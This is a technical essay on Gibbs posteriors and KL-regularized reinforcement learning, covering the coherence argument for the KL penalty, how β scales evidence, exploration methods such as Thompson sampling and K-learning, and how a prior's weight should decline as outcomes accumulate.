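This is a Gibbs posterior with evidence rate w. The formula reduces to Bayes' rule when the loss is the negative log-likelihood and w is 1. It gives the target distribution of KL-regularized reinforcement learning when θ is a choice, the loss is the negative reward, and w is 1/β. The reward does not have to be a probability or log-probability.

Bissiri and colleagues justify this formula by requiring coherence. Someone who updates a prior on one observation and then uses the result as the prior for a second should reach the same conclusion as someone who adds the two losses and updates once. The exponential has this property because exp(−a) × exp(−b) = exp(−(a + b)).

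They also derive the KL penalty from this requirement. They assume that the best posterior minimizes the expected loss plus some penalty for moving away from the prior. They prove that, within a broad family of penalties, only the KL divergence ensures that updating on two pieces of evidence in turn gives the same posterior as updating on both at once.

A KL penalty gives the same result whether rewards are applied in two updates or added together and applied in one, but a χ² penalty does not. Take two equally probable options with rewards of 1 and 0, set β = 1, and apply the same rewards twice. With the KL penalty, the first option's probability rises to 0.73 and then to 0.88, and a single update with doubled rewards also gives 0.88. With the χ² penalty, the two updates give 0.625 and then 0.742, but the single update gives 0.750. A research group using the χ² penalty would therefore reach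 a different conclusion if it reviewed its results every month than if it reviewed the same results once a year.

This is a better argument for the KL penalty than convenience is, but it assumes that developers use each outcome only once. Suppose they train at β = 0.1, make the trained model the new reference policy, and train again on the same rewards. C's probability rises from 0.906 to 0.998 even though no new project has finished.

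Coherence also requires adding the losses from separate observations rather than averaging them. Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, write the exponent as the average loss multiplied by the number of observations, so that a large sample eventually outweighs the prior. The usual objective in reinforcement learning has no such multiplier, so an average reward of 0.9 has the same effect at a given β whether it comes from five projects or 500.

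Bissiri and colleagues also apply their formula to information that has no probability model. In their example, an expert states that θ is close to zero, and they represent this statement with a loss proportional to θ². A reward function is similar, because it scores the options without specifying what anyone would observe. But we can't check exp(−w × loss) against how often something happens, as we could with a claimed success probability.

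Statisticians disagree about how much coherence matters. Martin and Syring don't find it a compelling justification by itself. They want a Gibbs posterior to be reliable in repeated use, so that its 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. In *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023) point out that Gibbs posteriors generally don't meet this standard. They propose a version that does in large samples, but it is not coherent.

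Coherence is most useful when evidence arrives in stages. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) uses Gibbs posteriors to choose a series of experiments, with each posterior serving as the prior for the next. In one simulation, the task was to find two hidden signal sources from measurements, some of which were corrupted. The standard Bayesian method failed to find both sources, while the Gibbs version succeeded because its loss gave less weight to suspicious measurements. A model that learns from research projects as they finish would also update in stages, so it is reasonable to want coherence from it, although coherence does not make the model's probabilities accurate.

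### What β measures

The Gibbs posterior doesn't determine the evidence rate. Martin and Syring explain that multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't change which θ minimizes it, but does change the posterior. In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the rewards and β affect the target distribution only through r/β. Multiplying both by the same number therefore leaves the distribution unchanged, and Levine notes that we could omit β by building it into the reward.

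If the rewards were citation counts instead of scores between 0 and 1, ten extra citations would count as 100 nats of evidence at β = 0.1, enough to overwhelm almost any prior.

The scale can also change unnoticed. Under the experts' policy, the average rewards of the three directions have a standard deviation of about 0.19. If developers standardize the rewards by dividing them by this number and keep β at 0.1, the effect is the same as lowering β to about 0.019 on the original scale. In a field where the average rewards differed more, the same setting would correspond to a higher β on the original scale, so two groups could both report β = 0.1 while trusting their experts to very different degrees.

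The reward's scale cannot be chosen freely when the reward is the logarithm of a success probability. Doubling the reward changes the event from one success to two, and an observer can tell which of these occurred. This is the main practical difference between conditioning on success and using a Gibbs posterior. It also explains why, as Korbak and colleagues concede, their view offers little help with settings such as β. Under their argument, exp(r/β) can serve as evidence whatever positive value β takes, so the argument gives no basis for choosing one value over another.

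We also cannot treat the evidence rate as another unknown and infer it with Bayes' rule. Martin and Syring point out that the data carry no direct information about it, because it is not a property of the process that generated the data. Statisticians have to set it another way, such as by checking how reliable the resulting posterior would be on resampled data.

### Lucky outcomes

So far each direction has had a single reward, but real projects in the same direction turn out differently. The KL-regularized objective averages the rewards of a direction's possible results, then exponentiates the average. Applying the optimality event to individual results exponentiates each reward before averaging, which favors risky directions, just as it does in decisions over many steps.

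For example, at β = 0.1, the odds of a direction that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability would increase by a factor of 74 relative to one that always earns 0.5, although both have the same average reward.

Conditioning on an observed result can reward luck too, if the result leaves out how bad the failures are. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with three actions, each chosen a third of the time in the training data. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but has an average payoff of −2.5, and the third never pays exactly 1. A model that imitates only the attempts that paid 1 takes the losing gamble a third of the time, for an average payoff of −0.17. More data would not help, because the proportions among the selected attempts stay the same. The tilt instead uses the average payoffs, so at β = 1 it would favor the safe action over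 the gamble by 33 to 1.

The proposed solution groups attempts so that luck does not affect which group an attempt falls into, then conditions on each group's average result. This raised the best average payoff on the gambling game from about 0 to the maximum of 1, and the score on the puzzle game 2048 from 0.57 to 0.81 out of 1.

When a project takes several steps, studying only the successes also gives a distorted picture of how often each step goes well. Suppose a pilot study has a 20% chance of a promising result, and the project succeeds 90% of the time after a promising pilot and 10% of the time otherwise. Then 26% of projects succeed, and 69% of those had a promising pilot. Someone who studied only the successes would expect pilots to go well more than three times as often as they do.

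This does not always make the choices worse. When success is a yes-or-no event, conditioning on it multiplies each action's probability by that action's average success rate, including the unlucky cases, so Russo can prove that the overall success rate does not fall. The danger is greater when a threshold turns a graded result into a success or failure. Russo warns that a threshold can speed up improvement but may also direct it towards a different goal. For instance, counting only very highly cited papers as successes would favor research directions with a few spectacular results, even if most of their projects failed.

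This kind of luck doesn't affect a language model while it writes an answer. But if the answer is a research proposal, luck affects the result later, when somebody carries out the project. The choice of training method can then matter. Reinforcement learning and reward-weighted fine-tuning have the same target when every option has a fixed reward, as in Fan's analysis, but their targets can differ when the results are noisy.

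Suppose each project in the example earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and β is 0.1. Reinforcement learning averages over the results, so its target is still 1% A, 8% B and 91% C. Reward-weighted fine-tuning gives each success a weight of exp(10), about 22,000, and each failure a weight of 1. In effect the model imitates only the successes, and its target is 45% A, 40% B and 15% C, the same as conditioning on one success. Developers can avoid this by averaging the results in each direction before they exponentiate, if each direction has enough finished projects for a reliable average.

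## Why a posterior over choices is not a belief about which choice is best

The target distribution at β = 0.1 puts 91% on direction C. This is the probability of choosing C, not the probability that C is the best direction. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu) warns against confusing the two, and objects that the exponential tilt treats each option's estimated average reward as exact, however uncertain the estimate is.

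### Three outcomes or three thousand

Suppose experts pick two directions equally often, and finished projects average a reward of 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second. At β = 0.1, the KL-regularized update gives the first direction a probability of 73%, regardless of how many projects were averaged.

The probability that the first direction is better depends heavily on the number of projects. If the rewards of individual projects have a standard deviation of 0.5, and we start with no opinion about each direction's average reward, this probability is about 60% after three projects in each direction and nearly 100% after 3,000. If we read the tilt's 73% as a belief, it is too confident after three projects and far too cautious after 3,000.

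O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, uses a biased coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. After thousands of flips, we know the coin's probability of heads almost exactly, so there is little epistemic uncertainty left, meaning uncertainty from lack of data. The next flip is just as random as before. Similarly, more projects in C would tell us its success rate, but the outcome of any single project would still depend partly on luck.

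Lowering β as outcomes accumulate would help, but the same β applies to every option. If 70 of the experts' 100 projects are in A and only five are in C, we know A's average much better than C's, and one β can't reflect that difference.

### One unknown action

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu use a small problem to show the harm of ignoring this uncertainty. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 always gives the same reward, either +2 or −2, but the agent doesn't know which. Every other action gives 1 − ε, slightly less than action 1.

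The sensible approach is to try action 2 once, then keep choosing it if the reward is +2 or switch permanently to action 1 if the reward is −2. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice. With this approach it is at most 3, the difference between 1 and −2, and no method can guarantee less. If +2 and −2 are equally likely, the trial is worth making whenever more than three choices remain, because a good result gains 1 on every choice, while a bad one loses 3 once.

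The tilt almost never makes this trial. Take 100 actions, ε = 0.01, a uniform reference policy and an inverse temperature of 5. (The paper calls the inverse temperature β. It multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to 1/β in the notation used here, and 5 means β = 0.2.) Action 2 has an expected reward of 0, the average of +2 and −2, so the weights are:

- action 1: exp(1/0.2) ≈ 148
- action 2: exp(0/0.2) = 1
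- each of the other 98 actions: exp(0.99/0.2) ≈ 141, or about 13,835 together

The weights add up to about 13,985, so the policy tries action 2 about once in 14,000 choices. If action 2's reward is +2, each choice of another action loses about 1, and the expected loss before the first trial is around 14,000. A smaller β makes this worse, and at β = 0.1 the policy tries action 2 about once in two million choices. Even a very large β only brings the rate back up to the reference policy's one in 100.

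The tilt also puts 99% of its probability on the other 98 actions, none of which can be the best. That is reasonable for an objective that rewards staying close to a uniform reference, but absurd as a set of beliefs about which action is best.

### Thompson sampling

An exact Bayesian solution would consider how every possible result might change every later choice. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead, so researchers use approximations. One of the oldest is Thompson sampling, from 1933:

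1. Keep a probability distribution over what the average reward of each option might be.
2. Draw one complete set of rewards from that distribution.
3. Pick the option that is best according to the draw.
4. Observe the result, update the distribution with Bayes' rule, and start again.

The probability that this procedure picks an option equals the probability that the option is best, given the data so far. With the two research directions above, it picks the first about 60% of the time after three projects in each direction and almost always after 3,000.

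In the problem with one unknown action, action 2 pays +2 in half of the draws. Thompson sampling then tries it, which reveals its actual payoff. The other draws lead to action 1, which reveals nothing new, so the next choice again has a 50% chance of being action 2. On average, Thompson sampling first tries action 2 on the second choice. If action 2 is good, the expected regret is 1, from the choices made before trying it. If action 2 is bad, the regret is 3. The average is 2, compared with 1.5 for the exact Bayesian solution.

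Thompson sampling is meant for someone who has many choices left. On the last choice, action 1 is better because its reward is certain to be 1, while action 2 has an expected reward of 0. Thompson sampling would still pick action 2 half the time. A research group with funding for one more project should therefore not pick a direction at random, in proportion to its chance of being the best.

*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) adds a reference policy to Thompson sampling. Its method, KL-regularized Thompson sampling, draws a set of rewards in the same way but then tilts the reference policy by those rewards instead of picking the best option. In the example, with β = 0.2, a draw of +2 gives action 2 a probability of 61%, and a draw of −2 gives it a probability near zero. Across all draws, the method chooses action 2 about 31% of the time. The tilt that chose action 2 once in 14,000 choices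 used the same reference policy and β, so the whole difference comes from drawing the rewards instead of averaging them first.

### K-learning

K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, gets a similar effect without random draws. The tilt weights an option by exp(E[r]/β), the exponential of its expected reward. K-learning uses the expected exponential:

weight of x = E[exp(r(x)/β)]

The expectation is over the possible values of x's average reward, given the data. When there is no uncertainty about that average, K-learning and the tilt give x the same weight. For action 2 at β = 0.2, K-learning averages exp(10), about 22,026, and exp(−10), which is almost zero, to get a weight of about 11,013, while the tilt gives a weight of 1.

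The table shows how often each rule picks the different actions on the first choice.

| Rule | Action 1 | Action 2 | Other 98 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, β = 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.007% | 98.9% |
| KL-regularized Thompson sampling, β = 0.2 | 0.7% | 30.6% | 68.7% |
| K-learning, β = 0.2 | 0.6% | 44.1% | 55.3% |
| K-learning, best β (about 0.13) | 0.1% | 92.1% | 7.8% |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 50% | 0% |

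The "best β" in the table comes from O'Donoghue's method. For any β, β × ln Σ E[exp(r(x)/β)] is at least as large as the expected reward of the best action. K-learning chooses the β that minimizes this upper bound. Once somebody has tried action 2, no uncertainty remains, so the best β falls to zero and K-learning always picks the best action.

Exponentiating the results of individual projects before averaging them favors risky directions, however many projects have finished. Here the average runs over possible values of a direction's mean reward, and that uncertainty shrinks with data. When the uncertainty is roughly Gaussian, K-learning amounts to adding a bonus to each estimated reward:

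bonus = σ² / (2β × (n + 1))

where n is the number of outcomes observed for the option and σ describes how noisy the outcomes are. With σ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, 70 projects in A give a bonus of about 0.02, 25 in B give 0.05, and five in C give 0.21. C's bonus is worth about 2.1 nats. With ten times as many projects in every direction, C's bonus would fall to about 0.02. If we drop the bonus altogether, we are back to the tilt with a uniform reference.

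This bonus is a reason to try C, but it isn't evidence about whether C is good. A model should probably include it when recommending projects to a group that has many more to run, but should leave it out when predicting which project will succeed.

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu compared the methods on the unknown-action problem with ε = 0.001. Average regret was 2 for Thompson sampling and at most 2.2 for K-learning, regardless of the number of actions. Soft Q-learning is the multi-step version of the tilt, and its average regret grew in proportion to the number of actions even at the best temperature.

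In a harder test called DeepSea, a simulated agent starts in the top-left corner of a square grid and falls one row at each step, moving left or right as it does. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom-right corner, so the agent has to move right every time to reach it. On a grid with 20 rows, an agent choosing at random would succeed about once in a million attempts. Soft Q-learning's learning time grew very rapidly with grid size, while Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well on large grids. Versions of the three methods that used small neural networks gave similar results.

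### Sequences of choices

DeepSea is hard because one exploratory action achieves nothing unless others follow it. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) concludes that the probability of each action being best is the wrong quantity for such problems, even if we could calculate it exactly.

Their example is a chain of decisions, which we can picture as a project with ten stages. Each stage costs a little, and the group can stop at any of them. Finishing brings a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the group learns which only at the end. The best plan is to finish if the reward is +1 and never to start if it is −1. At every stage there is therefore a 50% chance that continuing is the best action, but a group that continued with that probability would finish only about one attempt in 1,024. It would often pay for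 one or more stages and then give up, which is not the best plan for either reward.

The correction is to compute the probability that each choice is best, given that the earlier choices were also best. After the first stage, finishing is the only plan consistent with having started, so the group always continues. It then needs two attempts on average to learn the answer. Thompson sampling does the same by drawing one set of rewards at the start of each attempt and following the best plan for those rewards throughout. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that, on average, it visits each situation and makes each choice there exactly as often as the corrected probabilities imply.

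These probabilities are usually too hard to compute, so they propose an approximation called VAPOR. It searches for the policy that maximizes

Σ λ × (expected reward + σ × √(−2 ln λ))

where λ is the probability that the policy reaches a given situation and makes a given choice there, and σ is the uncertainty about that choice's reward. The second term is largest for choices that are both uncertain and rare. K-learning is close to a special case in which one temperature has to serve every choice.

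VAPOR learned large DeepSea grids faster than Thompson sampling or K-learning. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks needed about half as much play to reach the peak score of an otherwise identical agent, and about two-thirds as much to reach that of an agent with the usual reward for varied behaviour. The simplified version does not follow the theory exactly, but the results suggest that tracking uncertainty can help well beyond small grids.

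In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) object to adding an uncertainty bonus to an estimated reward, because the estimate is least reliable when the bonus is largest. Their method takes a weighted average of the two instead. The bonus gets most of the weight when uncertainty about an option is high, and the weight shifts to the estimated reward as data arrive. On Loop, a standard test where the agent must find the more rewarding of two circular routes, the method averaged 395 points, compared with 377 for Thompson sampling and 233 for a method that used only the current estimates. On Chain, a noisier test, the corresponding scores were much closer, at 3,473, 3,158 and 3,078.

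Their DeepSea results conflict with the earlier ones about Thompson sampling, which did not scale well to large grids in their experiments. They suspect that it draws new rewards too often and keeps exploring after it should have settled. The case for tracking epistemic uncertainty doesn't depend on Thompson sampling, but the practical advantages of tracking it seem to vary with the details of the method.

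### Uncertainty in language models

A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to keep a separate reward distribution for each. Menet, Krause and Rahimi approximate these distributions by training 16 slightly different policies that share nearly all their parameters. The policies train on the same answers but with different random weights, so an answer may have zero weight for one policy and double weight for another. Their differences shrink where there is plenty of data and persist where there is little. Picking one policy at random to write each answer approximates KL-regularized Thompson sampling. In this framework, GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, is the special case with only one policy.

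They tested the method on 175 programming problems, training the model on a few public tests per problem and evaluating it on a much larger hidden set. The model overfitted to the public tests with GRPO, but with the 16 policies, its improvements on those tests carried over to the hidden ones. The GRPO model had an extra, fast-learning output layer to match the new design, so the result may exaggerate the advantage over standard GRPO. In a separate timing test on mathematics problems, the 16 policies added 7.7% to the running time.

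The theoretical guarantee covers exact KL-regularized Thompson sampling, and nobody has yet extended it to the approximation. Sharing most of the parameters may also make the policies agree more than they should, which would understate the uncertainty.

### Where exploration is not the bottleneck

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu acknowledge that methods based on the tilt can perform extremely well when efficient exploration is not the main difficulty. It often isn't in RLHF, because the reference model already writes reasonable answers, developers can sample thousands more with little compute, and there is no reward that the model could discover only by making an unlikely choice.

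Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, make this defense precise. Their algorithm fits a preference model to people's comparisons, computes the best KL-regularized policy as if the fit were exact, collects another comparison and repeats. It adds no bonus for uncertainty. They prove that its total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This is because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the tilt can never reduce an option's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β), so the algorithm keeps sampling every option that the reference policy supports. In their simulations, it did about as well as methods with bonuses.

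The guarantee has two weaknesses as an answer to the objection. It contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 72 billion at β = 0.04. It also measures regret against the best KL-regularized policy instead of the best option. In the unknown-action problem at β = 0.2, if action 2 has a reward of +2, a policy that never tries it loses about 1 in reward per choice, but only about 0.19 on the regularized objective. The regularized loss is smaller because even the best regularized policy would choose action 2 only 61% of the time.

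The algorithm also explores by comparing, in every round, one answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy. If the experts' policy were the reference, the human prior would determine what gets explored this way. C would be the second option in one comparison out of 20, however low its estimated reward.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies the narrower question of how soon the fitted reward ranks the right answer first. If the best answer beats all the others by some minimum margin, and the set of reward functions under consideration includes the true one, the expected error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons sampled from the reference policy. The fitted reward can therefore rank the best option first while the policy still spreads probability over several. The minimum margin is a strong assumption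 for research, where two directions may be almost equally good.

### What experts' choices can and cannot repair

A human prior over choices is most valuable when there are too many options to try. In *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) start from a pretrained language model and gradually adjust it towards generating each candidate with the probability that it is the best. One task was to write code for quantum circuits. Starting from a uniform distribution over texts produced no valid code. Starting from the pretrained model worked, but results were much worse when the prompt left out the number of qubits, the basic units of the circuit. On another task, training too aggressively brought quick gains, but then the model lost its prior knowledge and stopped improving.

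Experts may also know which uncertain options are worth trying, and their choices can reflect this knowledge. But a prior over choices is a clumsy substitute for tracking uncertainty. Suppose experts picked action 2 in the earlier problem 10% of the time and spread their other choices evenly. At β = 0.2, the tilted policy would try it only about once in 1,300 choices. For the policy to try it half the time, the experts would have to pick it 99.3% of the time.

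A preference that strong would remain after the uncertainty that justified it was gone. If action 2 turned out to give a reward of 0.5, the policy would still choose it 92% of the time, even though action 1 gives twice the reward. K-learning's bonus would have shrunk after the first trial, but the prior's contribution stays the same until somebody changes the reference policy or β.

We also can't tell from the experts' 5% for C why they avoided it. Exploring C more is a good idea if hardly anybody has tried it, but not if many people did and were disappointed. To tell these cases apart, a model needs the number of outcomes behind each judgment, or a prior over rewards that includes how confident the experts are. But Ma and Lee construct a problem with two options in which a confidently wrong prior over rewards leaves so little uncertainty that their method is likely to keep choosing the worse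 one.

The tilt also cannot find choices that the experts' policy almost never produces. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) points out that common algorithms such as GRPO make no progress if the initial model has very little chance of producing a rewarded answer. They then have no successes to reinforce. An unfashionable research direction could be in this position, with no results, good or bad, because nobody has started a project there.

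## How the weight of the prior should fall as outcomes accumulate

With a fixed β, the experts' policy has as much influence on a model trained on three thousand projects as on one trained on three. Under Bayes' rule, β should fall in inverse proportion to the number of outcomes if they are independent and equally informative. Methods designed for the worst case lower it more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

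### Adding up independent outcomes

Suppose a research group finishes one project in each of A, B and C every year, and call each year's results a round. Let β₁ be the KL coefficient that suits a single round, so that a reward of r adds r/β₁ nats. Nats from independent evidence add up. After n rounds, the exponent for a direction is therefore

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/β₁ = n × r̄/β₁ = r̄/(β₁/n)

where r̄ is the direction's average reward. Developers who use average rewards in the objective should therefore set the coefficient to β₁/n. They could equally keep β₁ and add up the rewards instead of averaging them.

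Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, writes the ordinary Bayesian posterior in the same form, as the distribution that minimizes the average negative log-likelihood of n observations plus 1/n times the KL divergence from the prior. Here β₁ is 1 because a log-likelihood is already in nats.

If β₁ is 1 and the average rewards stay at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the target distribution changes as follows.

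| Rounds | Coefficient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.615 | 0.296 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.335 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.298 | 0.353 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.083 | 0.906 |
| 25 | 0.04 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 |

Each round moves the log-odds between A and C by 0.7 nats towards C. The experts' prior favours A by 2.64 nats, so C overtakes A in the fourth round. If C's average reward were only 0.1 higher than A's, C would take 27 rounds to overtake A.

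The calculation assumes that every round scores every direction. If some directions have more projects than others, adding up rewards favors the ones people tried most. The experts' 70 projects in A average a reward of 0.2 and total 14, while five projects in C average 0.9 but total only 4.5.

It also assumes independence, which is often doubtful in research because projects may share a dataset, a benchmark or a bug. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n outcomes give as much information about their average as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 outcomes are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of outcomes is equivalent to more than ten, so the coefficient should never fall below a tenth of β₁.

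### Pseudo-outcomes

The same arithmetic is more familiar when the prior is a belief about a success rate. Suppose experts expect 60% of projects in some direction to succeed, and their confidence is worth 20 real outcomes. We can treat this belief as 20 pseudo-outcomes, 12 successes and eight failures, and add the real results to them. If m is the number of pseudo-outcomes and n the number of real ones,

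estimated success rate = (m × 0.6 + successes) / (m + n)

In both columns below, 30% of the real projects succeeded.

| Confidence of the prior | After 3 successes in 10 | After 30 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 20 outcomes | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Worth 200 outcomes | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The prior's share of the estimate is m/(m + n), where m is the number of pseudo-outcomes assigned to the prior and n is the number of projects with observed outcomes. If m is 20, the share falls from two-thirds after ten projects to one-sixth after 100. If m is 200, the share is still two-thirds after 100 projects.

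This estimate is also the value of p that minimizes

(observed rate − p)² + (m/n) × (0.6 − p)²

so it too balances fit to the data against distance from the prior, with a coefficient that falls as 1/n. The number of pseudo-outcomes plays the part of β₁.

The prior and the data have equal weight when n equals m, which suggests a way to ask experts how confident they are. If an expert would lower an estimate from 60% to 45% after seeing six of 20 projects succeed, halfway to the observed rate of 30%, then their prior has the weight of 20 outcomes. This weight may be too high, and a later section covers overconfident priors.

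The experts' policy has no comparable number. It records that they chose A 70% of the time, but not how many results it would take to change their minds. Developers supply that information when they choose β₁.

### Unreliable outcomes

A reported result can be wrong. Suppose each outcome is a direct comparison between A and C, and names the worse direction with probability e. The hypothesis that C is better then gives a probability of 1 − e to each result in C's favor, while the opposite hypothesis gives it a probability of e. One such result changes the log-odds by

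ln[(1 − e)/e]

If we give a hypothesis a reward of 1 for each result it predicts correctly and 0 for each one it gets wrong, the exponential tilt makes the same update when

β = 1 / ln[(1 − e)/e]

*Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) uses a noise model in which each label is wrong with probability e, so a set of labels has probability e^(number wrong) × (1 − e)^(number right).

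| Probability that a label is wrong | Nats per label | Matching β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 2.47 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.34 |

At e = 0.5 the labels are random, so the matching β is infinite. As e approaches zero, so does β, because one perfectly reliable result would be conclusive.

Suppose experts believe, at odds of 14 to 1, that A is better than C. If labels are wrong 5% of the time, one result in C's favor is enough to reverse that opinion. At 25%, results for C have to outnumber results for A by three, and at 40%, by seven.

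When the reward is the average of n independent labels, each with error rate e, the KL coefficient β should be 1/(n × ln[(1 − e)/e]). At β = 0.04, a common setting when a program checks the answers, one unit of reward counts as 25 nats of evidence. That is the right weight for a single label with an error rate of one in 72 billion, or for about 23 independent labels that are each wrong a quarter of the time. Developers who use this setting are usually trying to raise the reward rather than to represent a belief, but anyone who wants to interpret the result as a posterior would have to justify one of those figures.

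The formula also assumes that both kinds of error are equally common. In research, a good idea might fail because of a bug more often than a bad one succeeds by luck. Suppose good directions succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 10%. A success then adds ln 7, or 1.95 nats, to the log-odds that a direction is good, and a failure subtracts ln 3, or 1.10 nats, so a success should count for almost twice as much as a failure. Developers can use these values as the rewards and set β to 1.

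### Evidence that misleads a Bayesian

Bayes' rule gives the 1/n rate only if the assumed noise model is right. Zhu and colleagues study what can happen when it is wrong. They consider prediction rules that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether a project will succeed, and a learner that chooses a distribution over these rules by minimizing

n × (entropy of the error rate on the data) + λ × KL from the prior

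The entropy is low when the error rate is close to zero. Setting λ to 1 gives a Bayesian posterior that uses an error rate estimated from the same data. Dividing the whole expression by n makes the coefficient on the KL divergence λ/n, so λ = 1 gives the 1/n rule.

In one worst-case analysis, the best rule errs 10% of the time, but the learner's error rate ends up close to 28% however much data it has, even though the best rule has a substantial prior probability.

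The prior in their example also covers infinitely many worse rules, including rules that are each wrong 25% of the time. Each of these has a 0.75ⁿ chance of fitting all n outcomes, so we expect one perfect record among roughly 1.33ⁿ of them. Spreading the prior over that many rules lowers each one's log prior by about 0.288 nats per outcome. The best rule's errors lower its log likelihood by 0.325 nats per outcome, the entropy of a 10% error rate. The rule with the perfect record therefore ends up with a higher posterior probability than the best rule, and its lead grows with the amount of data.

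This would not happen if the best rule's errors were pure noise, unrelated to anything the other rules use, because a perfect record would be too rare. In the example, the other rules contain information about when the best rule will fail. Similarly, in research, the best simple rule for predicting success might fail mostly on projects with unusual features, and a model might be able to choose among millions of rules based on such features. Some of those rules would then fit the past very well without being good predictors.

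The remedy is to let λ grow with n. Zhu and colleagues prove that the learner's error approaches that of the best rule if λ grows without limit but more slowly than n/log n. The best choice of λ is about √n, so the coefficient on the KL divergence falls as 1/√n. If λ grows faster than n, the learner returns to the prior instead of learning from the data. A fixed β on average rewards corresponds to λ growing in proportion to n, and if β is large enough, the prior keeps the learner from ever reaching the best rule.

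### Exponential weights

A different argument for the square root makes no assumption about how outcomes arise. The exponential weights algorithm, also called Hedge, repeatedly chooses among several options and learns afterwards how all of them did. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) states a version with an explicit prior, in which the weight of an option is

π0(x) × exp(−η × total loss so far)

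With losses replaced by rewards, this is a Gibbs posterior with evidence rate η. (In this literature, an "expert" is one of the options, not a person.)

For rewards between 0 and 1, Alquier's tutorial includes a guarantee for this algorithm. After T rounds, its regret compared with always choosing option x is at most

ln(1/π0(x))/η + ηT/8

The proof follows the total weight, W = Σ π0(x) × exp(η × total reward of x), which is the same quantity as Z in the formula for the target distribution. W is at least as large as the contribution from any one option, so

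ln W ≥ ln π0(x) + η × (total reward of x)

In each round, ln W grows by the logarithm of the average of exp(η × reward), taken over the learner's current probabilities. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding limits this growth to η × (the learner's expected reward) + η²/8. Adding up the rounds gives

ln W ≤ η × (total expected reward of the learner) + η²T/8

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η gives the guarantee.

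The prior appears only through ln(1/π0(x)), the number of nats by which it underrates the best option. If that option is C, this is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. If it is A, it is only 0.36. The evidence rate that minimizes the bound is

η = √(8 × ln(1/π0(x)) / T)

and the regret is then at most √(T × ln(1/π0(x))/2). Over 100 rounds, that is about 12 units of reward if C is best and four if A is best. A uniform prior over the three directions would give seven in either case. The experts' prior therefore reduces the guaranteed loss if they are right and increases it if they are wrong, but even a prior of 5% on the best option does limited damage.

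Under this formula, when C is the best option, a unit of reward counts for 0.49 nats at T = 100 and 0.049 nats at T = 10,000. The coefficient on the average reward is 1/(ηT), so it falls in proportion to 1/√T.

The more outcomes there are, the less weight each should get. Suppose two options, X and Y, start out equally probable. In the first round, X earns 0.5 and Y earns nothing. In every later round, the option that is behind earns 1 and the other earns nothing, so either option alone would earn about half a unit per round. From the second round on, a learner with an evidence rate of 1 gives 62% of its probability to the option that is about to earn nothing. Over 10,000 rounds, it earns about 1,200 units less than either option alone would. At 0.024, the rate recommended for that many rounds, the shortfall is about 30 units.

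This is a severe test, because research outcomes are not normally chosen to work against the person learning from them. But fashions do reverse, and a research direction may do worse once everybody has moved into it. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) reports that the √T rate cannot be improved for bounded losses in general, and that setting the best evidence rate requires knowing T in advance. It also describes a version for problems where the best option changes over time, with a guarantee that depends on the number of changes.

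The square root disappears if each option assigns probabilities to the outcomes and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) gives the bound as ln(1/π0(x))/η, for any η up to 1. At η = 1 the algorithm is Bayes' rule, and the bound holds because the total probability that the mixture gives to the data, Σ π0(x) × P(data | x), is at least π0(x) × P(data | x) for any single option. If C makes the best predictions, the learner's total log score is therefore never more than 3.0 nats behind C's, however many outcomes there are.

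A constant evidence rate is safe here, so the coefficient can fall as 1/n. This does not contradict Zhu and colleagues, because they count wrong answers, while the bound concerns the log score. The choice between the two rates therefore depends partly on whether rewards are log probabilities, which success rates, preference scores and citation counts are not.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Alquier's main subject is a family of guarantees about performance on new data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Suppose that outcomes are independent draws from one source and losses lie between 0 and 1. Then for any λ chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − ε, every distribution ρ over the options satisfies

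expected future loss ≤ average observed loss + λ/(8n) + [KL(ρ‖π0) + ln(1/ε)]/λ

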